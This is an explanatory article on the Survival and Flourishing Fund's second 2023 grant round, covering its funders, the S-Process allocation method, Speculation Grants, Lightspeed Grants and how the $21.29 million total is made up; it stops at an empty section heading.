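# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's second grant round of 2023 (SFF-2023-H2)

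## The fund, its two funders and the call for applications

SFF-2023-H2 was a grant round that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran in the second half of 2023. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and investor, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. When SFF announced the results, it expected recipients to get $21.29 million in connection with the round, including $9.16 million through its own recommendation procedure (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

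### Who does what

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications through a website and has a changing group of independent assessors, called Recommenders, judge them. It then passes the resulting recommendations to donors, called Funders, who decide what to give. The S-Process, short for "simulation process", turns both groups' judgements into sums of money. SFF's stated cause is very broad, the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, but its recommendations lean heavily towards organisations working on the dangers of AI.

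SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which had received the money from Tallinn. BERI is a charity that gives free services to university groups working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed the S-Process. By early 2020 SFF had taken over most of BERI's grantmaking, according to *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum.

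Tallinn can give money by two routes. One is SFF's donor-advised fund, an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that takes SFF's advice on gifts from the account. The other is Survival and Flourishing .Com (SFC), a public benefit corporation that passes Tallinn's money to organisations that are not charities and develops the software for the S-Process. The results table for 2023-H2 therefore has separate columns for "Jaan Tallinn via SFF" and "Jaan Tallinn via SFC", next to one for FLI. All the money in the "via SFF" column is Tallinn's, as SFF was not a Funder in this round.

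### The two Funders and their priorities

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, and a former investor in and director of the AI company DeepMind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Jaan Tallinn*. He also co-founded FLI, so the round's two Funders were hardly independent of each other. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called him the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the threat from AI.

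His giving in these years followed a public commitment, announced in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), to give at least a set amount each year from 2020 to 2024. For 2023 the minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network. That price was $1,190.03, which made the commitment $23.8 million. Tallinn reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) that his donations had funded $44 million of "endpoint grants", which are roughly grants to the organisations that do the work. The year before, he had made $23 million of such grants against a commitment of $19.9 million (*Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*, 2023).

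The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. In *Realising Aspirational Futures* (2024), it called itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It gives grants and does its own policy work. When it announced an earlier grants programme, it said the focus was existential risk and gave aligning powerful AI with humanity's interests as an example.

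For the 2023-H2 round, each Funder supplied a statement of the areas it particularly wanted to fund. SFF referred applicants to the two statements but did not describe their contents in the call. Under SFF's general policy, Funders' priorities guide the assessors, who are free to support applications outside those priorities and sometimes do. The grants each Funder made in 2023 are indirect evidence of its priorities. They are better evidence for FLI than for Tallinn because FLI's list of grants is short.

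FLI's part of the round came to four recommendations, worth $1.548 million together:

- AI Impacts, which does forecasting and research on AI strategy;
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks;
- the Oxford China Policy Lab, which studies the risks of competition between the United States and China;
- The Future Society, which works on AI governance.

All four work on policy or strategy rather than technical research. FLI funded a wider range of work over the whole year. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* lists sixteen institutional grants, including grants for technical alignment research at FAR AI and Redwood Research and for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which was building tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. Nine of the sixteen, including those three, went to organisations or projects that also appear in the Survival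 and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which covers the first half of the year. FLI probably did much of its technical giving through that earlier round, which would explain why this round includes so little of it.

Tallinn's interests are harder to infer from his grants because he funded so many things. The two largest donations in a reader's ranking of his 2023 giving, posted beneath his overview on LessWrong, are $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $1.846 million to the Alignment Research Center for its evaluations team. SFF had recommended $3.247 million for that team in 2023-H1, and since FLI also lists it as a grantee, the two Funders seem to have shared the cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation is in neither of SFF's lists for 2023, so Tallinn's largest gift of the year evidently went through some other channel.

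### The terms of the call

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated in its *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) that the round would distribute between $9 million and $21 million. Applications were due on 27 June 2023, with separate forms for charities and companies, and SFF planned to distribute the money by the end of September.

Anyone who applied by the earlier deadline of 20 June could also ask for a Speculation Grant, a fast advance that people affiliated with SFF could approve before the round finished.

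| Date (2023) | What SFF planned |
|---|---|
| 20 June | Last day to apply early and to request a Speculation Grant |
| 27 June | Main deadline |
| 25 July | Most decisions on Speculation Grants made |
| 29 August | Most Speculation Grant money paid |
| End of September | Funds from the round distributed |

SFF told applicants that the fast money could arrive as little as a week after the request, but an applicant whose advance came on 29 August, at the late end of the timetable, would have had it only about a month before everyone else. The first round of 2023 gave early applicants a longer lead. The *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* set the main deadline at 30 January. SFF promised most decisions on fast money by 7 February and most payments by 14 March, about eleven weeks before the round as a whole was to finish paying out at the end of May. SFF also said in that round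 that each approving grantor could give at most $200,000. The 2023-H2 call contains no such cap.

SFF also accepted late applications, but the evaluators did not have to look at them, and late applicants could not get a Speculation Grant that counted in this round.

### Companies as applicants

The call's one new rule let for-profit companies apply to SFF for the first time. They could ask for "non-dilutive" grants, in which the donor receives no shares, and the money had to serve a philanthropic objective.

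Until then, a project without charitable status had needed a charity's backing. The 2020 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum listed three options: belong to an established charity, found one, or find one willing to act as sponsor. SFF's website still carried a similar statement above an early version of the 2023-H2 call. It described SFF's grants as going to existing charities and directed projects with no institutional home to a separate programme for smaller grants and service contracts.

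SFF expected most or all of the grants to for-profit companies to come from Tallinn via SFC, and it ruled out any from FLI. The early version of the call named only SFC as the expected source. SFF later changed this to Tallinn via SFC, which is more accurate because SFC was passing on his money. Companies therefore had, in effect, one donor to persuade.

SFC's standard terms require a grant recipient to spend the money only on the stated purpose, unless SFC agrees otherwise in writing, and to indemnify Tallinn and SFC against claims arising from the recipient's business. Only two organisations, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, have an amount in the SFC column of the 2023-H2 results, so only a small part of the round went through this new route. SFF again offered a form for non-dilutive grants to for-profits in its *Application Announcement* (2024) for the following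 round, and by 2026 its list of recommendations included companies such as TamperSec, Inc. and Pronomos Capital Management, LLC as direct recipients.

### The round in SFF's series

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published an estimate before each round and a total after it. The figures below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. "H1" and "H2" mean the first and second halves of a year, and "Q4" means the last quarter.

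| Round | Estimate ($ million) | Outcome ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | 1–2 | 2.01 |
| 2020-H1 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 |
| 2020-H2 | 2.5–3 | 3.625 |
| 2021-H1 | 9–10 | 9.756 |
| 2021-H2 | 8–12 | 9.609 |
| 2022-H1 | 5–10 | 8.063 |
| 2022-H2 | 8 | 10 |
| 2023-H1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2023-H2 | 9–21 | 21.29 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 |
| 2024, flexHEGs | 1–4 | 4.1 |

The last row is a themed round on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a proposal for building safeguards into AI chips. SFF reported the amounts it expected to be distributed for the last three rows, and the amounts actually distributed for the earlier ones.

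No round's grants totaled less than SFF had estimated, and most totaled more. The largest difference was in 2023-H1, when SFF forecast about $10 million and the grants totaled $21 million. That may be why SFF's estimate for 2023-H2 spanned $12 million, the widest range in the series.

2023-H2 was much smaller than 2023-H1, although the totals in the column are similar. The 2023-H2 total of $21.29 million includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate round with its own evaluators, which SFF added to the announcement at Tallinn's request. SFF's own procedure recommended $9.16 million, which was at the bottom of the estimated range, less than half of the 2023-H1 figure, and close to the amounts from SFF's rounds in 2021 and 2022.

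Tallinn is the only Funder who appears throughout. In the first round he shared the role with SFF itself, which still had its own money to give, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). The *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) names both of them and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who joined that year. By the *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), SFF was no longer a Funder, which left Tallinn and McCaleb. Three Funders took part in the second half of 2021, according to a summary of the *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021). Tallinn was the only Funder in both halves of 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) for the first and the *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) for the second.

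FLI joined as a Funder in 2023-H1, apparently after applications had opened. SFF named only Tallinn in the call for that round but listed both him and FLI as Funders when it announced the results. A second donor may account for some of the unexpected $11 million, but FLI's share can't be calculated because SFF did not split that round's amounts by Funder. The 2023-H2 call was therefore the first in which applicants could see that FLI's money was available. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Tallinn as the sole Funder again.

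## How six Recommenders' judgements became grant amounts

Six Recommenders judged the applications to SFF-2023-H2. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names a Recommender only with that person's consent. Recommenders may show their own scores to anyone, as long as they respect applicants' privacy and don't identify colleagues who asked for anonymity.

At least under its 2026 rules, SFF draws up its list of candidate Recommenders with the round's Funders. In 2021 Tallinn approached people he thought would do the job well, then picked the final group partly at random. He wanted a variety of views and a mix of new and returning members.

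### From scores to sums of money

The S-Process rests on the marginal value function, a curve stating how much good each further dollar to an applicant would do. The curve normally slopes downwards, since an organisation's first $50,000 may pay for its best idea and its tenth $50,000 for something less urgent. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Each Recommender enters a marginal value function for each application.
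2. The software goes round the Recommenders in turn. On each turn it allocates a small sum ($1,000 in the 2021 and 2024 rounds) to the applicant for which that Recommender puts the highest value on the next dollar, given what all the Recommenders have allocated so far.
3. The Recommenders look at the results and choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like.
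4. They revise their curves after the discussion, and the software recalculates the table. This goes on until the end of the last meeting, when the inputs become final.
5. The Funders enter value functions too, but theirs are for the Recommenders. The more a Funder values deferring to someone, the more money that person allocates.
6. The Funders make final adjustments to the amounts they intend to give.

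It is called a "simulation process" because everyone can try out many ways of delegating the money and see what grants would result. Some Recommenders can have much more influence than others. In 2021, the Recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

In 2023-H2 the calculation also accounted for the amounts Lightspeed Grants had already settled, so that applicants to both rounds would not accidentally get too much.

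The result does not bind the Funders. They can support a project that the S-Process did not recommend, and they can talk to the Recommenders outside the meetings as much as they want. The published table for 2023-H2 does not show which Recommenders backed a grant or how much a Funder adjusted it.

### A worked example

In this fictional example, two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $20,000 each to allocate among three applicants, Aspen, Birch and Cedar. They allocate $10,000 per turn. The table shows the value each Recommender puts on the first, second and third $10,000 for each applicant.

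| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 10, 8, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 2 |
| Birch | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 3 | 4.5, 3.5, 1.5 |
| Cedar | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4 |

Ana goes first and gives $10,000 to Aspen, which she values at 10. Ben gives $10,000 to Birch, which he values at 9. On her second turn, Ana values a second $10,000 for Aspen at 8 and a first $10,000 for Cedar at 6, so she gives the money to Aspen. Ben values a second $10,000 for Birch at 7 and a first $10,000 for Cedar at 6, so he gives the money to Birch. Aspen and Birch end up with $20,000 each, and Cedar gets nothing, although it is the only applicant they both like.

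Now suppose the software ranked each $10,000 by the average of the two scores. The four highest averages are Cedar's 6 and 5, Aspen's 5 and Birch's 4.5. Cedar would get $20,000, and Aspen and Birch would get $10,000 each.

Averaging produces grants worth 41 points to Ana and Ben together, compared with 34 for the grants made in turn. But these totals are only meaningful if a point represents the same value to Ana as to Ben, and there's no reason to think it does. Averaging also lets a Recommender gain influence by writing bigger numbers. If Ben multiplied all his scores by ten, his order of preference and the grants made in turn would stay the same, but averaging would now give Birch and Cedar $20,000 each and Aspen nothing.

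Whether Cedar gets money depends on the size of the budget and the Funders' views. With $60,000, Ana and Ben would each have a third turn, and both would give that $10,000 to Cedar because they value it more there than at their favourites. If the Funders let Ana allocate $30,000 of the original $40,000 and Ben $10,000, Aspen gets $20,000, and Birch and Cedar get $10,000 each.

SFF intends this bias towards enthusiasm. It says the S-Process generally favours things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. This helps unusual projects, which may have one strong supporter among several sceptics, but disadvantages applicants that everyone considers fairly good, at least when money is short.

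### Serving as a Recommender

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was a Recommender in 2021 and 2024. His accounts describe those panels, not the 2023-H2 panel, but the basic method was the same.

In 2021 a Recommender drew each curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money would stop being useful, and how the curve bent in between. This rewarded applicants for asking for a lot. Take the simplest case, a straight line. If the first dollar has value *v* and money stops being useful at *L* dollars, then the next dollar after *x* dollars has the value

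*v*(1 − *x*/*L*).

If the money runs out when the value of the next dollar has fallen to half of *v*, the applicant gets *L*/2. An applicant that persuades the Recommender it could use $500,000 then gets $250,000, while one that persuades the Recommender it could use $200,000 gets $100,000, even if the Recommender thinks equally well of both.

By 2024 SFF had changed the form. Zvi (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, explained that Recommenders could now build a curve out of straight pieces, so they could put a very high value on an organisation's first $100,000 and almost none on anything beyond that. After his first round, he had publicly described the incentive to ask for more, and in 2024 he saw many applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent. He went through the applications again to adjust for this and tried to reward modest requests. He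 guessed that asking for more still helped applicants slightly on average, though it hurt them with at least one Recommender.

The shortage of time seems harder to fix. In 2024 the panel had well over 100 applications to evaluate and met three or four times, for three hours each. Each Recommender's decisions affected about $1 million. Zvi, who compared the work to blitz chess, read most applications once, looked at some of the documents and moved on. Most of the applicants he investigated further got little more than a call of 30 to 60 minutes.

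An applicant needs only one Recommender to take a serious interest, which helps a little here, but somebody still has to notice the applicant. Zvi was most confident when he had a signal that was hard to fake, such as excellent work he could check or a recommendation from someone he trusted. He thought this clearly favoured insiders, and did not know how to prevent it under this kind of structure. But the panel changes from round to round, so an applicant whom one group overlooks may do better with the next.

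Personal connections can also count against an applicant. In 2021 the panel voted on every declared conflict of interest. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or allocate the applicant any money. Zvi had to step aside when the panel considered Lightcone Infrastructure, and believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. Recusal hurts an applicant less under the S-Process than under a majority vote, because any other Recommender can still fund the applicant. It matters most when the recused Recommender was the applicant's strongest supporter.

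A Recommender in a later round was more critical of the whole arrangement, and in the post *SFF is very suboptimal* called the process slow and bad for both applicants and Recommenders. The Recommender still estimated that the grants probably had over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. This is one person's rough judgement, and the head of the company that runs SFF has replied to the post.

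### Objecting to a grant

In the example, Ben's score of zero for Aspen could mean that he thought it useless or that he thought it would do serious harm. The software treats both opinions alike, which is an important problem because Ana can fund Aspen even in the second case.

Ben's main remedy is to persuade her, though he might also persuade the Funders, who make the final decision. In 2021, SFF initially also let any Recommender keep a grant off the public list by objecting to it, although the grant would still be paid. The panel unanimously gave up this right because its members wanted the list to be complete and worried that anyone who had a veto and didn't use it would seem to have endorsed every grant.

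SFF's announcements now use asterisks instead. Each asterisk beside a grant means that one Recommender wished to disendorse it publicly. SFF reported none for 2023-H2, and there were none in 2022-H2 or 2023-H1.

None of the six Recommenders felt strongly enough about a listed grant to object in public, but this is weak evidence that they agreed. A Recommender could have scored a project at zero and argued against it in the meetings, then chosen not to object publicly. Objections may also have stopped some grants before the list came out.

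Later panels did use the asterisks. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute and put two asterisks beside its name. The whole amount came from Recommenders on one of the round's three tracks. The institute had received a recommendation of $315,000 in 2023-H1 without any public objection, so one panel's judgement of a project does not reliably predict the next panel's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts two asterisks beside Ovelle Bio and one beside Zig Zag Technology.

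### Speculation Grants

Some applicants to 2023-H2 already had a Speculation Grant before the Recommenders finished. A single person, called a Speculator or Speculation Grantor, can approve one.

If an applicant has received *Y* dollars this way and the round then recommends *Z* dollars in total, SFF recommends a further payment of

max(0, *Z* − *Y*).

The applicant therefore receives the larger of the advance and the recommendation. In 2023-H2 the AI Governance & Strategy team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had an advance of $175,000 and a recommendation of $402,000, which left $227,000 to pay. The Topos Institute had an advance of $70,000 and a recommendation of $4,000, so it could keep the $70,000 but was due nothing more.

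The panel's opinion also affects the Speculator, who has a limited budget for making these grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, illustrates the method with a Speculator called Alice and an applicant called the Beta Institute:

1. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute. She has $150,000 left.
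2. In the next round, the software uses the Recommenders' curves to value that $50,000. It counts the best dollar that Tallinn gives in the round as worth $1 and measures every other dollar against it. The grant comes out at $33,000, so its average dollar was about two-thirds as good as the best one.
3. Tallinn chooses a total sum for topping up all the Speculators' budgets. In the example it is three times the combined value of their grants, measured in the same way.
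4. Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 added to her budget, which rises to $249,000.

Alice's budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how much weight SFF plans to give her judgement, and none of the money belongs to her. If she is also a Recommender in the round, SFF removes her scores before valuing her grant.

The multiplier is the same for every Speculator, so Alice's share of the top-up rises or falls with her score. At a multiplier of three, she would have needed a value of about $16,700 to get her $50,000 back. If Tallinn's total is smaller than the sum of the grants under evaluation, the whole programme shrinks.

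A Speculator who wants a bigger budget therefore has to guess what the next panel will like. SFF still lets Speculators spend their budgets on projects that the panel probably won't value.

When the programme began in 2022, it had about 20 volunteers with a combined budget of around $4 million, or roughly $200,000 each, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Their early grants included $30,000 each to the Eugene Math Circle and AddisCoder, and SFF warned that the grants might not match its own long-term vision. By the 2025 update, there were about 40 Speculators with around $20 million between them.

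### Changes before and after the round

The core method did not change between the two rounds of 2023, and SFF described it in identical words both times. Its shorter account of 2022-H2 leaves out turn-taking and approval voting, but the software was already allocating money in turns in 2021. On turn-taking, at least, SFF seems to have improved its explanation without changing the method.

The next round, the only one in 2024, had twelve Recommenders, twice as many as before. Six served on the Main Track, three on a Fairness Track and three on a Freedom Track. Zvi, who was on the Freedom Track, complained that its three Recommenders could compare notes with each other but not with the other nine, which made it hard to divide up the work.

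The Survival and Flourishing Fund also introduced a "synthetic mean Recommender" that year, a simulated panel member whose scores are the average of everyone else's. This gives applicants like Cedar a chance of funding. The Future Society, for example, got nothing from any of the three tracks in 2024 but $97,000 from the synthetic Recommender. The effect on the whole round was modest, since the synthetic Recommender accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended. In 2025 SFF said that it weighted the average to give each Recommender equal influence, which should prevent those who use bigger numbers from counting for more.

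The main new feature in 2025 was the matching pledge, a promise to give money if the recipient raises some from other donors. Applicants propose a matching rate, an amount they want as an ordinary grant, and a deadline for raising the rest (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*). The software boosts these proposals because they would bring in outside money. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025 took this form. SFF also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a set of recommendations for other donors beyond what Tallinn was funding.

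The tracks became less distinct. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected the Freedom Track's Recommenders to allocate between $2 million and $4 million in 2025, but they allocated $13.99 million, much of it to applications that weren't specifically about freedom. For 2026, SFF kept the three tracks and added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own Recommenders.

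The most important change for applicants was to Speculation Grants, which were optional in 2023-H2. By 2024 an application needed at least $10,000 from Speculators to be sure of reaching the panel. Zvi thought this greatly improved the applications the Recommenders saw, but it also means that a Speculator now has to back an unusual project before any Recommender has to consider it.

Under the 2026 rules, Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, and they can add applications without one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says they rarely do, and that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. That figure covers only applications that reached a panel, so it doesn't measure a new applicant's chance of getting one.

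## How the $21.29 million total is made up

The headline total has three parts. SFF's S-Process recommended $9.16 million and Lightspeed Grants recommended $9.62 million. The remaining $2.51 million comes from earlier grants that turned out larger than the amounts later recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes these three figures, and adding up the columns of its table gives a finer split:

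| Part of the total | Amount ($) |
|---|---|
| S-Process: Tallinn via SFF | 7,101,000 |
| S-Process: FLI | 1,548,000 |
| S-Process: Tallinn via SFC | 513,206 |
| Lightspeed Grants, first tranche | 5,669,156 |
| Lightspeed Grants, second tranche | 3,954,259 |
| Speculation Grants above the recommended amounts | 1,733,827 |
| Tallinn's grant to MIT above the recommended amount | 777,000 |
| **Total** | **21,296,448** |

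The exact sum rounds to $21.30 million, so SFF probably added rounded subtotals. Everything except FLI's $1.548 million is in a column under Tallinn's name, so his share is about 93%.

The $21.29 million total exceeds SFF's estimate of $9 million to $21 million, as SFF says, but only because it includes Lightspeed. Without Lightspeed, the total is $11.67 million, towards the lower end of the range.

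### The money above the recommended amounts

Seven recipients had Speculation Grants larger than the amounts later recommended for them, and kept the difference:

| Recipient | Speculation Grant ($) | Recommendations it replaced ($) | Excess ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program (SERI MATS) | 885,000 | 345,818 | 539,182 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | 577,000 | 60,000 | 517,000 |
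| Orthogonal | 275,000 | 55,000 | 220,000 |
| Wytham Abbey | 275,000 | 76,000 | 199,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 600,000 | 420,000 | 180,000 |
| Topos Institute | 70,000 | 4,000 | 66,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | 13,645 | 1,000 | 12,645 |

CLTR also had a recommendation of $769,000 from FLI, and the Oxford China Policy Lab had one of $252,000. SFF evidently counted their advances against Tallinn's recommendations alone. If it had counted them against FLI's as well, neither recipient would have had an excess, and the $2.51 million would have been $1.98 million.

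The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) records fit this reading. Its page *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* lists the full $769,000, and its page *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) lists the full $252,000. Both pages label the sum an "amount recommended", so they don't prove that FLI paid it.

The other $777,000 comes from one grant. Before the S-Process finished, Tallinn decided on his own to give $1 million to the research group of Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and another of FLI's co-founders. The S-Process then recommended $223,000 for the group. The larger grant replaced the smaller one, so MIT was to receive $1 million in total. SFF lists both amounts in the "Jaan Tallinn via SFF" column and names MIT as the receiving charity.

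### How to read a row

Many cells in SFF's table contain a second amount in brackets, and its meaning depends on the symbol beside it:

- **†** marks a Speculation Grant, to be compared with the recommendation in front of it.
- **‡** marks the first tranche of a Lightspeed grant. The figure in front of it is the whole Lightspeed grant, so subtracting one from the other gives the second tranche.
- **§** marks Tallinn's $1 million grant to MIT.
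- **¶** appears beside a Lightspeed grant when a Speculation Grant replaced both its second tranche and the S-Process recommendation. The recipient gets the Speculation Grant plus the first tranche.

Three rows show how much difference the symbols make. All amounts are in dollars.

| | CLTR | SERI MATS | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, first tranche | 226,500 | 0 | 438,000 |
| Lightspeed, second tranche | 0 | 297,818 | 55,000 |
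| FLI | 769,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tallinn via SFF | 60,000 | 48,000 | 0 |
| Speculation Grant | 577,000 | 885,000 | 275,000 |
| **Meant to be paid** | **1,572,500** | **885,000** | **713,000** |

CLTR, the British think tank, has no ¶. Its Speculation Grant replaces Tallinn's $60,000, and the Lightspeed and FLI grants come on top.

SERI MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, has a ¶. Its Speculation Grant replaces both recommendations, and it had no first tranche to add. Adding up every figure in the row would give $1.23 million, almost $350,000 too much. MATS London Ltd has a separate row, with a Lightspeed grant of $282,300.

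Orthogonal, an alignment research group, is also marked ¶, so it keeps only the first of its two tranches. The S-Process panel recommended nothing for it, yet it was to receive more than most of the organisations the panel supported.

The list of all grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's homepage gives different figures for this round: $829,000 for CLTR, $345,000 for SERI MATS, $55,000 for Orthogonal and $223,000 for MIT. These figures combine the S-Process recommendations with second-tranche Lightspeed money and leave out the larger grants that replaced them. The announcement's table better shows what each recipient was meant to get.

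### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, ran Lightspeed Grants. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, had spent more than five years assessing grants for SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, another funder of work on existential risk. He thought applicants waited too long for answers, often for months without news. He also wanted to prevent what he called "donor chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay first.

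Habryka (2023) set a $5 million budget for the round in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. Applicants could request between $5,000 and $5 million on a form he expected to take an hour or two. They would normally hear back within 30 to 60 days but could opt for an answer within 14 days.

Lightspeed received about 600 requests for roughly $150 million, or $350 million if every applicant got the most it asked for. Habryka thought that $15–20 million of these requests met the bar he had used at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, and that with more time he might have found another $5–10 million. If he was right, Lightspeed could fund only about half to two-thirds of the good work he had already found. This was one evaluator's estimate, though, and he was also looking for more donors.

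Lightspeed eventually recommended grants of between $1,000 and $493,000 to 95 recipients. The first tranche of $5.67 million was close to the original budget and went to 68 of them. The second tranche of $3.95 million was split about equally between increasing the grants of some of those 68 and funding 27 new recipients. Habryka later said that extra money had let Lightspeed reverse some rejections, probably referring to this second tranche.

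The table attributes all of this money to Tallinn. SFF calls him the *largest* Funder of Lightspeed, which suggests there were others, but it doesn't name them or show what they gave.

#### Evaluators and the refund rule

Lightspeed had about five evaluators, none of whom served on SFF's panels for 2023-H1 or 2023-H2. They scored applicants and received their budgets much as SFF's Recommenders do. For its fast grants, Lightspeed let SFF's Speculators spend their existing budgets on Lightspeed applicants. This may be how Orthogonal got a Speculation Grant without a recommendation from SFF's panel.

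Lightspeed also had a rule for grants that several evaluators wanted to make:

1. Each evaluator spends their whole budget as if nobody else were giving money.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same part of a grant, they split the cost and get the rest back. If four of them each give an organisation its first $1,000, it receives $1,000, and each evaluator pays $250 and gets a refund of $750.
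3. Each evaluator spends the refund on whatever they would fund next.
4. The software repeats these steps until the refunds are close to zero.

Take Ana and Ben from the earlier example, with $30,000 each. Ana gives $20,000 to Aspen and $10,000 to Cedar, while Ben gives $20,000 to Birch and $10,000 to Cedar. They have both paid for Cedar's first $10,000, so each gets $5,000 back. Both would spend that on Cedar too, so they overlap again and each gets $2,500 back. Cedar's grant grows towards

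$10,000 + $5,000 + $2,500 + … = $20,000,

with Ana and Ben each paying half. Taking turns would give the same result in this case. The aim of the refunds is to keep donors from paying twice for the same thing, and also from leaving a project unfunded because each expects another to pay. Habryka said the method relied on some "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions", and that he had settled on it after trying many others.

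#### Why Lightspeed's amounts came first

Lightspeed and SFF worked at the same time, with similar applicants and the same main donor, so SFF used Lightspeed's settled amounts in its own calculation. Eleven recipients have recommendations from both.

A small S-Process recommendation therefore doesn't always mean that the panel thought little of an applicant. The panel recommended nothing for Orthogonal, but Lightspeed had already recommended $493,000. The Recommenders may have thought the project was weak or that it already had enough money, and the table doesn't show which.

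#### Was it fast?

JJ Hepburn, who commented publicly on the round afterwards, thought the name "Lightspeed" had raised expectations too high. He also thought the S-Process was an odd choice for a fast fund because, as far as he knew, nobody had ever run it quickly, and one missing input could delay the whole calculation. Decisions took much longer than he had expected. He still considered the round quick by the standards of the field, praised its communication with applicants and wanted Lightcone to run it again.

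Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood both systems. Each lets a large group of people approve urgent grants on their own, and he knew of no faster way to make grants. He said everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant, and the main decisions had come on time or perhaps a week or two late.

An email from Lightspeed casts some doubt on the two-week claim. On 29 July, more than three weeks after applications closed, Lightspeed told over 200 applicants who had asked to be considered for a fast grant that the time for such grants was over. They could expect a final decision around 14 August and any money by the end of that month. This was still much faster than the months-long waits Habryka had set out to fix. Hepburn was right that the full evaluation was the slow part, but, as Habryka said, urgent applicants didn't always have to wait for it.

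#### Why there was no second round

Lightspeed paid honoraria of $20,000 to five evaluators and took up about eight months of Lightcone's staff time. Much of this was Habryka's time, which he valued at around $700,000 a year to the organisation, although he took no salary. He thought Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to keep running such rounds, roughly 5% of the amount this round recommended.

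He was interested in trying again but said money was a major obstacle. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had told Lightcone it would pay only for work on LessWrong, and that support soon ended too. FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was also suing Lightcone, which made it hard to hand out millions of dollars.

The published record largely supports Habryka's account of Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023) lists $2.96 million over two years, recommended in October 2023. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, so the restriction was slightly looser than he suggested. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work.

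### SFF's own figure for 2023

SFF seems to leave Lightspeed out of its yearly giving totals. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* includes a copy of SFF's homepage from February 2026, which lists $33 million for 2023.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the first half of 2023 adds up to $20.74 million, including one Speculation Grant that exceeded its recommendation. The second half comes to $11.67 million without Lightspeed. Speculation Grants also replaced $0.45 million of Lightspeed's second tranche, and SFF counts that money as paid by SFF or SFC, so it belongs in the second half too. The total for the year is then about $32.9 million, or about $42 million with all of Lightspeed included.

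The match is good but not conclusive, because SFF's yearly figures don't always agree with its round totals. The same homepage lists $16 million for 2022, but SFF reported about $18 million for that year's two rounds.

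## Who received the money

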